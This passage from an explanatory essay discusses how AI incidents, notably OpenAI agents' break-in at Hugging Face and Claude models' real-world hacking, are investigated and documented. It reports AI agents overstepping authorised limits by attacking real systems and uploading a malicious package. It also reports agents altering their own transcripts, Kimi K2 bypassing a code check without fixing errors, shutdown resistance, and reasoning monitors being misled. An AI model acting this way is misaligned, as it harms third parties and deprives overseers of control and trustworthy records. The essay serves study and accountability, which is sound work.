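OpenAI asked for the last of these. METR had earlier published a list of topics that such an investigation should cover. The agreement omitted three of them: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

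These limits shaped the findings. A reconstruction that answers the seven questions will contain a great deal about agents and the test and very little about managers, which is another case of "what you look for is what you find". The lack of detail about managers is therefore not evidence of how well they did. The question about the test was fair, and the answer was yes, but there was no matching question about the training.

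The investigators also could not run the research model, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using. So nobody outside OpenAI could change one factor and repeat the test, as researchers had done with Gemini's resistance to shutdown.

The investigators were originally due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises with about 285 transcripts, which the company had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied almost every transcript that mentioned the board. The investigators checked the new set by tracing 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that had sent them, and concluded that it covered well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

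In September Fortune (2026) asked why the investigators had only six days, why they could not examine the earlier break-ins, and why OpenAI failed to preserve about 10 per cent of the agents' logs. In the last question, Fortune assumes a cause that METR did not establish. Wijk and colleagues had records of slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board, and they attribute the gap partly to resets of the agents' virtual computers. Some transcripts also ended early for reasons they could not determine.

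The sharpest criticism concerns the METR report's independence. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it commented on the emphasis and tone. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Jackson and Ford called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". Singh argues that evaluators need access that a company can't withdraw when it dislikes their conclusions.

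Wijk and colleagues reply in the same footnote that they stand by their substantive claims. They took no payment, but they used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 for the analysis. They also state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They mention that OpenAI removed background on how it trained and used the research model, which a reader would need to judge the explanation based on training.

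The pressure they describe seems more likely to have softened or shortened the report than to have produced false findings. Several of the report's findings were awkward for OpenAI, including the altered transcripts and the agents' main motive.

Agreement between the two August reports is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work, and METR worked from records that OpenAI had supplied. Nguyen and colleagues point out that nearly everything the public knows about the break-in comes from those two reports, OpenAI's August talk, and a timeline by Hugging Face. Only the timeline comes from a company other than OpenAI that had its own records of the attack.

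### Later disclosures and official inquiries

Lawmakers responded before the main evidence was out. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) reports that members of Congress introduced two bills two days after OpenAI's first announcement. The AI Kill Switch Act, whose sponsors cited the break-in, would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports.

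The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that decisions about supervising the models and resuming the runs fall under commitments that state attorneys general obtained when OpenAI restructured. An article in Tech Policy Press described the incident as "a foreseeable governance failure" and called for congressional oversight. "Foreseeable" is easier to defend here than it was for Amazon's outages, because OpenAI's own records contain warnings from before the breach.

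Nguyen and colleagues write that by early November, other companies and outside researchers had disclosed at least a dozen more cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI, and they link to an NBC News report on a previously undisclosed case in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. If those incidents had similar causes, they weaken the claim that July was an outlier. OpenAI had also dismissed three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Nguyen and colleagues call the dismissals "telling", but the dismissals do not show whether the researchers were right.

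A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a coalition of state attorneys general were by then investigating the incident, as were the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida individually. California's attorney general had served a subpoena. Investigators with subpoena power can ask for records that METR could not get under its agreement, such as the messages staff sent one another when they let the evaluation continue on 27 June and restarted it on 7 July.

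## How to document incidents and successes so that false explanations can be caught

Whether outsiders can check an explanation of an AI incident depends on what people wrote down at the time, what they changed later and what they left out. Accident investigators and AI researchers have developed several documentation habits that make wrong explanations easier to catch. These habits also work for successes, which usually get less scrutiny.

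### A dated factual record, kept apart from the analysis

The most basic habit is to write down what happened, with times and sources, before explaining it. Air accident investigators do this routinely, and international civil aviation rules give their final reports separate parts for factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. A reader who rejects the analysis can still use the facts. The separation also makes it harder to decide which facts mattered after learning the outcome, as Fischhoff's students did.

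Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what such a record should contain when an AI agent is involved:

- an activity log with every input and output of the model and of the software around it, including web pages it read and its written reasoning
- the exact version of the model, its settings, and a log of what changed between versions
- details of the tools the agent used, such as its permissions, any errors, and the state of each tool before and after (for example, the contents of a shopping cart)

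Investigators should record a model's written reasoning as what the model wrote, not as an established fact about why it acted. For example, in 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed this incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

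Full logs take up storage and reduce privacy. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies kept nothing. An investigator who arrives two months after an incident may find no log. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when an investigation looks likely or when agents do riskier work, such as making financial decisions.

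Companies also have to protect the logs from the agents, as the false entries in OpenAI's transcripts showed. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

### Corrections that leave the first explanation visible

Early explanations are often wrong because they are written before all the evidence is in. If a company silently replaces one, readers can't see what changed or why, and people who repeat the old version don't know that the company has withdrawn it. A dated correction gives the old explanation, the new one and the evidence for the change.

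Anthropic did this for its own incidents. On 30 July 2026, it described the three it then knew about as closer to operational failures, and said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In a later assessment, Anthropic repeated that explanation and withdrew it. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It also wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed", when the only basis for them was what Claude had written.

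The same document corrects the number of incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

The main drawback of a visible correction is embarrassment, and a lawyer may worry that an admitted error will be used in court. Corrections also reach fewer people than the original claim, as happened with the Air Force drone story. They mostly help people who go back to the source, including the journalists and database editors whose versions others will copy.

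### Rival explanations and the tests that separate them

Investigators can also list every explanation that still fits the facts, write down what each predicts, and look for a test where their predictions differ. This makes it harder to settle on the first plausible story and builds on the finding that thinking about alternative causes can reduce hindsight bias.

Different explanations of an incident can call for different fixes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay by researchers who investigate why models misbehave, gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape oversight, it will find a way around the filter.

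The essay also describes an investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The researchers asked it to set up an automatic check on some code and then save its work. The code already contained many errors, so the check blocked the save. In 13 per cent of runs, Kimi violated its instructions by getting around the check without fixing all the errors.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
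|---|---|---|
| Kimi avoids tedious work | It cheats less when there are fewer errors to fix | It did |
| Kimi wrongly thinks it should leave the errors alone | It sometimes gives that answer when asked about the situation as an outsider | It never did |
| Kimi knows the developer would object | After cheating, it more often picks a narrow review that would miss the cheating | It never did |

The researchers concluded that Kimi was avoiding effort, but found no substantial evidence that it knew it was acting against the developer's wishes. They are less sure of the second conclusion, because Kimi may have recognised the test or not understood it. Nobody can check the answer against a model's true motive, so the related paper *Model Incrimination* relies on agreement among several independent experiments.

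Anthropic ran similar tests on Mythos 5, restarting it from points in the original transcript and editing the evidence it saw. If the model had attacked only because it honestly believed it was in a simulation, clearer signs of the real internet should have stopped it. Those signs made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same tool results one at a time without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Claude Opus 4.7, in a separate incident, knew its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it attack much less often.

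The essay lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations, but a list of examples can't show how often this happens. One of the ten is Gemini's resistance to shutdown, a problem that clearer instructions solved for some companies' models but not for all. Anthropic's correction replaced a mild explanation with a more worrying one. A list of rival explanations should therefore include some that are more alarming than the first one and some that are less.

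Predictions can also help resolve disputes that would otherwise be about wording. One researcher summed up recent hacking incidents to Scientific American as "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, was more struck by how often agents chose routes that their operators had not authorised. If permissive instructions fully explained the incidents, agents should stay within limits once someone states them. Anthropic built an exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These results support Hobbhahn's view, although the exercise was a simulation and people still decide what agents can access.

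Rerunning an incident takes more labour than any of the other habits, and too many false alarms would make it impossible. Investigators need the full message history and a copy of the files as they were at the time, and outside websites may have changed since. Rerunning also depends on models continuing to write readable reasoning, because investigators get most of their ideas about what to test from it.

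### What nobody examined, and who could redact

A report should also state which questions it left out, who set those limits, what material the investigators saw, and who could delete passages. Otherwise readers may assume that a cause the report doesn't mention was investigated and ruled out.

The METR report on the Hugging Face break-in is a good model, despite the limits on the inquiry. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI at the outset that they could describe the scope and terms of their work, and they put a statement about redactions on the first page. OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the report puts paraphrases in curly brackets. It uses angle brackets where the investigators were unsure what an agent had meant. These marks let readers tell the agents' words from the investigators' interpretation.

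Anthropic's assessment similarly notes that the company has studied the fourth incident less closely than the others, and that the assessment leaves out another incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute. It also gives the terms of METR's separate investigation, which will last eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are much more generous than OpenAI's, though METR can extend the investigation only if Anthropic agrees.

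Such statements take little time to write, but they give critics material. They also don't remove the limits they describe.

### A source for every retold story

People who retell an incident should name their source, give its date and repeat any doubts stated in it. Readers can then see when many versions have a single origin, which may be the case for the tank story.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, requires coders to support each label with the shortest passage that states it, copied character for character from the incident records or linked articles. If nobody can find the passage there, the label is void. Coders record what happened according to the sources, not what could have happened, and enter "unknown" when no passage supports an answer. They also treat the labels that database editors have already assigned as claims to check.

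Under this rule, nobody could label AI the main cause of the Amazon outage without quoting someone who had said so. But the rule only ensures that a label matches its source, so it would at first have allowed the drone story, because Colonel Hamilton really had told it.

Checking every label takes time, and some sources have to stay private. METR (2026) draws its collection of agent incidents from public documents, private reports by companies, and cheating in METR's own tests. Readers can't check a private report, but they can give it less weight if they know a company supplied it.

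### Dividing the credit for a success

When a problem goes away, the developer has often changed several things at once. Take an invented example in which a developer retrains a model and also rewrites its prompts. Testing all four combinations gives these rates of misbehaviour:

| | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old training | 10% | 3% |
| New training | 6% | 1% |

Misbehaviour fell by 9 percentage points, from 10 to 1 per cent. A developer who had tested only the first and last versions might credit the training with all 9. The four rates show that this would be wrong, but they don't give a single answer, because the effect of each change depends on which came first. If the training came first, it removed 4 points and the prompts then removed 5. If the prompts came first, they removed 7 points and the training only 2. Averaging over the two orders gives

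$$\text{training} = \frac{4+2}{2} = 3 \qquad \text{prompts} = \frac{5+7}{2} = 6$$

Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, the shares always add up to the total. The but-for test leaves 2 of the 9 points unassigned, because undoing the training in the final version would bring back 2 points of misbehaviour and undoing the prompts would bring back 5.

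Giving both orders equal weight is a convention. A developer deciding which change to keep should look at the 2 and the 5, because those figures describe the current model. A report should therefore publish all four rates and present the split as a summary of them.

The rates also need to come from enough test runs. With 100 runs of each version, each rate's standard error would be about 2.2 points, so the 3-point effect attributed to the training could easily be chance. With 1,000 runs, the standard error would be about 0.7 points. Each added change doubles the number of versions, so fully separating the effects of five changes would take 32 versions, and retraining a large model even once is expensive.

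Testing each change separately takes less work but can miss what the changes do together. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI later wrote that the changes behind the update "had looked beneficial individually" but might have caused the problem in combination.

Anthropic was suitably cautious in explaining why its newer models show less biased reasoning. It found no single root cause of biased reasoning in Mythos 5, and the behavior did not become more common during the training runs it examined. In an experiment, adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a new test. Anthropic concludes only that this training "may account for some of the improvement". The experiment shows that it can help, but not how much of the actual improvement it produced.

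A success can also be luck. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an unreleased research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real. When the researchers reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking. Without those reruns, a report could easily have credited the model's good judgement.

### Proposals for investigating causes

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst incidents. Investigators would first establish what the models did, under what conditions and with what safeguards,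 whether the models deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators would then look for the cause, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly, and check whether the developer's planned remedies would address that cause.

METR asks for investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ablations of the training data would help further. Of METR's requests, running the models is the most important for testing rival explanations.

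Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training data. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as unclear instructions or a web page with hidden commands. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. The public notices show that its filters failed, but not whether the model mistook the hidden commands for the user's or recognised them and obeyed anyway.

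The framework has no separate category for management decisions, such as OpenAI's decision to restart its tests after a break-in. An aviation classification system that Ezell and colleagues cite as a precedent has separate levels for organisational influences and unsafe supervision. An investigator who used only the three AI categories could describe the agents at Hugging Face in detail and never ask who had approved the restart.

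### What the reporting laws ask

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main schemes for reporting AI incidents. The schemes differ in whether they count near misses and in how much information they collect about causes.

| Scheme | Does it cover near misses? | What does it ask about the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | What went wrong and the likely cause, with root causes left to the final report |
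| California's SB 53 | Only some that involve deception by a model | Nothing specific |
| OECD reporting framework | No | Whether AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, with categories such as misuse, overreliance and human error |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | No single question, but editors can apply several sets of labels |

The EU gives a company 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. Asking for a likely cause first and a root cause later is sensible because it marks the first explanation as provisional. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. The law also doesn't cover near misses, so a company that avoided disaster by luck doesn't have to explain how.

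California's law requires less. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, a report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to, so a mistaken first explanation could stay on file uncorrected. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests, and the versions sent to legislators and the governor may be redacted (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the state's emergency office must produce a yearly summary, but the information will be anonymized and combined, so readers won't be able to check the explanation of a particular incident.

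The California definition also makes the duty to report an incident depend partly on its explanation. Most of the definition's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If staff decide that a model switched off a monitor because of a bug, they may conclude they have nothing to report. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably qualify only under this exception, and lawyers could dispute whether fooling an automated scorer counts.

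New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopts California's definition, so it has the same weakness. It gives developers 72 hours to report, which leaves even less time to establish a cause.

### What incident databases can show

Public databases rely mostly on news articles and voluntary reports, so they rarely contain the logs that could establish a cause. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misread a stop sign. Both crashes could have the same labels for harm and technical cause in a database, even though engineers would have to fix different faults.

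Automatic labelling adds another risk. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents and uses AI to describe them. Its entry on the Amazon outage, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*, states that Kiro made "unauthorized changes" and that its "malfunction" directly caused the harm. Neither claim is established. The Financial Times' sources said that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and nobody has published evidence of a malfunction. The entry mentions Amazon's explanation but calls the tool's autonomous actions "central to the events".

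The entry marks this text as AI-generated, and the page warns readers not to report it as the OECD's official view. But a researcher who downloads thousands of entries may keep the verdict without the warning. The verdict also went further than the OECD's definition of an AI incident requires. The definition covers events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system led to certain harms, so the monitor could have recorded that engineers were using Kiro and left open whether it had malfunctioned.

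A partial remedy is to mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential", as one set of labels hosted by the AI Incident Database does. Marking the cause in the Amazon entry as "potential" would have shown that it was still in dispute, and the label would have stayed with the entry in a spreadsheet.

### Legal exposure and trade secrets

Companies can reasonably fear that a candid account of an incident will be used against them in court. Ezell and colleagues note that the law on liability for AI incidents is unclear, which discourages companies from keeping and sharing full records. Aviation offers a partial answer by separating facts from analysis. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of lawsuits for damages, but courts can admit its investigators' factual reports. This lets investigators discuss causes openly while victims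 can still use the facts.

California protects companies by keeping the reports confidential. That may encourage them to be frank with officials, but it also means nobody outside government can catch a false explanation.

Trade secrets are a harder problem, because no one can judge an explanation based on training without details of the training. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators examine sensitive material on a company's premises or through restricted access to the model. Investigators can then state whether a redaction affected their conclusions, as METR did. Readers must trust the investigators, so this works best when the company has no power over the investigators' pay, future access or final text.

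### Delay when action is urgent

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and a company with a dangerous agent at large can't wait that long. But the company can usually contain the harm without knowing the cause. OpenAI, for example, could shut down its agents before anyone knew why they had attacked. While the cause is uncertain, the safest measures are those that would work under every explanation not yet ruled out.

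A developer can also publish quickly and still analyze carefully if the first report sticks to facts. Anthropic says its preliminary analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents promptly. It could have published the same facts on 30 July and written that it did not yet know why Claude had acted as it did. METR likewise suggests narrower initial investigations to establish the basic facts sooner.

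### Whether blame-free reviews protect companies

Air accident investigators aim to prevent the next crash, not to assign blame, partly so that people will tell them the truth. Critics fear that AI companies will use the same approach to avoid responsibility. If every incident has many contributing factors and no culprit, the company that profited from the system may pay nothing. In a paper on governing AI agents, OpenAI recognised a similar problem, that when several parties could each have prevented a harm, each can blame the others. The paper proposes that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes.

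An incident review can avoid assigning blame as long as someone else can assign responsibility. Investigators can promise not to punish a witness, while regulators and courts remain free to act on the evidence. The review should still describe each decision, including who approved it, what they knew and what else they could have done. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, calls aviation the gold standard because its investigators almost always examine the organisational decisions behind a technical failure, such as maintenance schedules and training. An insurer that has to pay for the next incident also has a financial reason to want those decisions in the report.

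The critics are right about the present arrangements, though. If a company reviews its own incident privately and no regulator or court follows up, it can explain what happened in full without being held accountable for it. Ezell and colleagues also find that there are not yet adequate ways to turn private analyses into public accountability.

### How well these practices work

There is little direct evidence that these practices reduce false explanations of AI incidents. Aviation's record is encouraging, but better aircraft, training and air traffic control also made flying safer, so nobody can credit the whole improvement to good reports. Sidhu and colleagues caution that collecting information about incidents does not by itself produce learning or reduce risk. Considering alternative causes has the most experimental support of these practices, but most of that support comes from psychology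 studies of individual judgements, not from investigations of AI.

Researchers can directly test whether a way of documenting incidents catches false explanations by using incidents whose true cause they planted. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a rough version in which an AI agent has to repay a friend. In one case, the agent has secret instructions to send the money to an account whose address differs from the friend's by one letter. In the other, the agent repays the friend normally, and the researchers then edit the record to show the misspelt address throughout. Each agent appears to have sent money to the wrong account, but only the first agent did. Researchers could give such cases to many investigators, ask a random half to list rival explanations and tests, and count how often each group blames the innocent agent.
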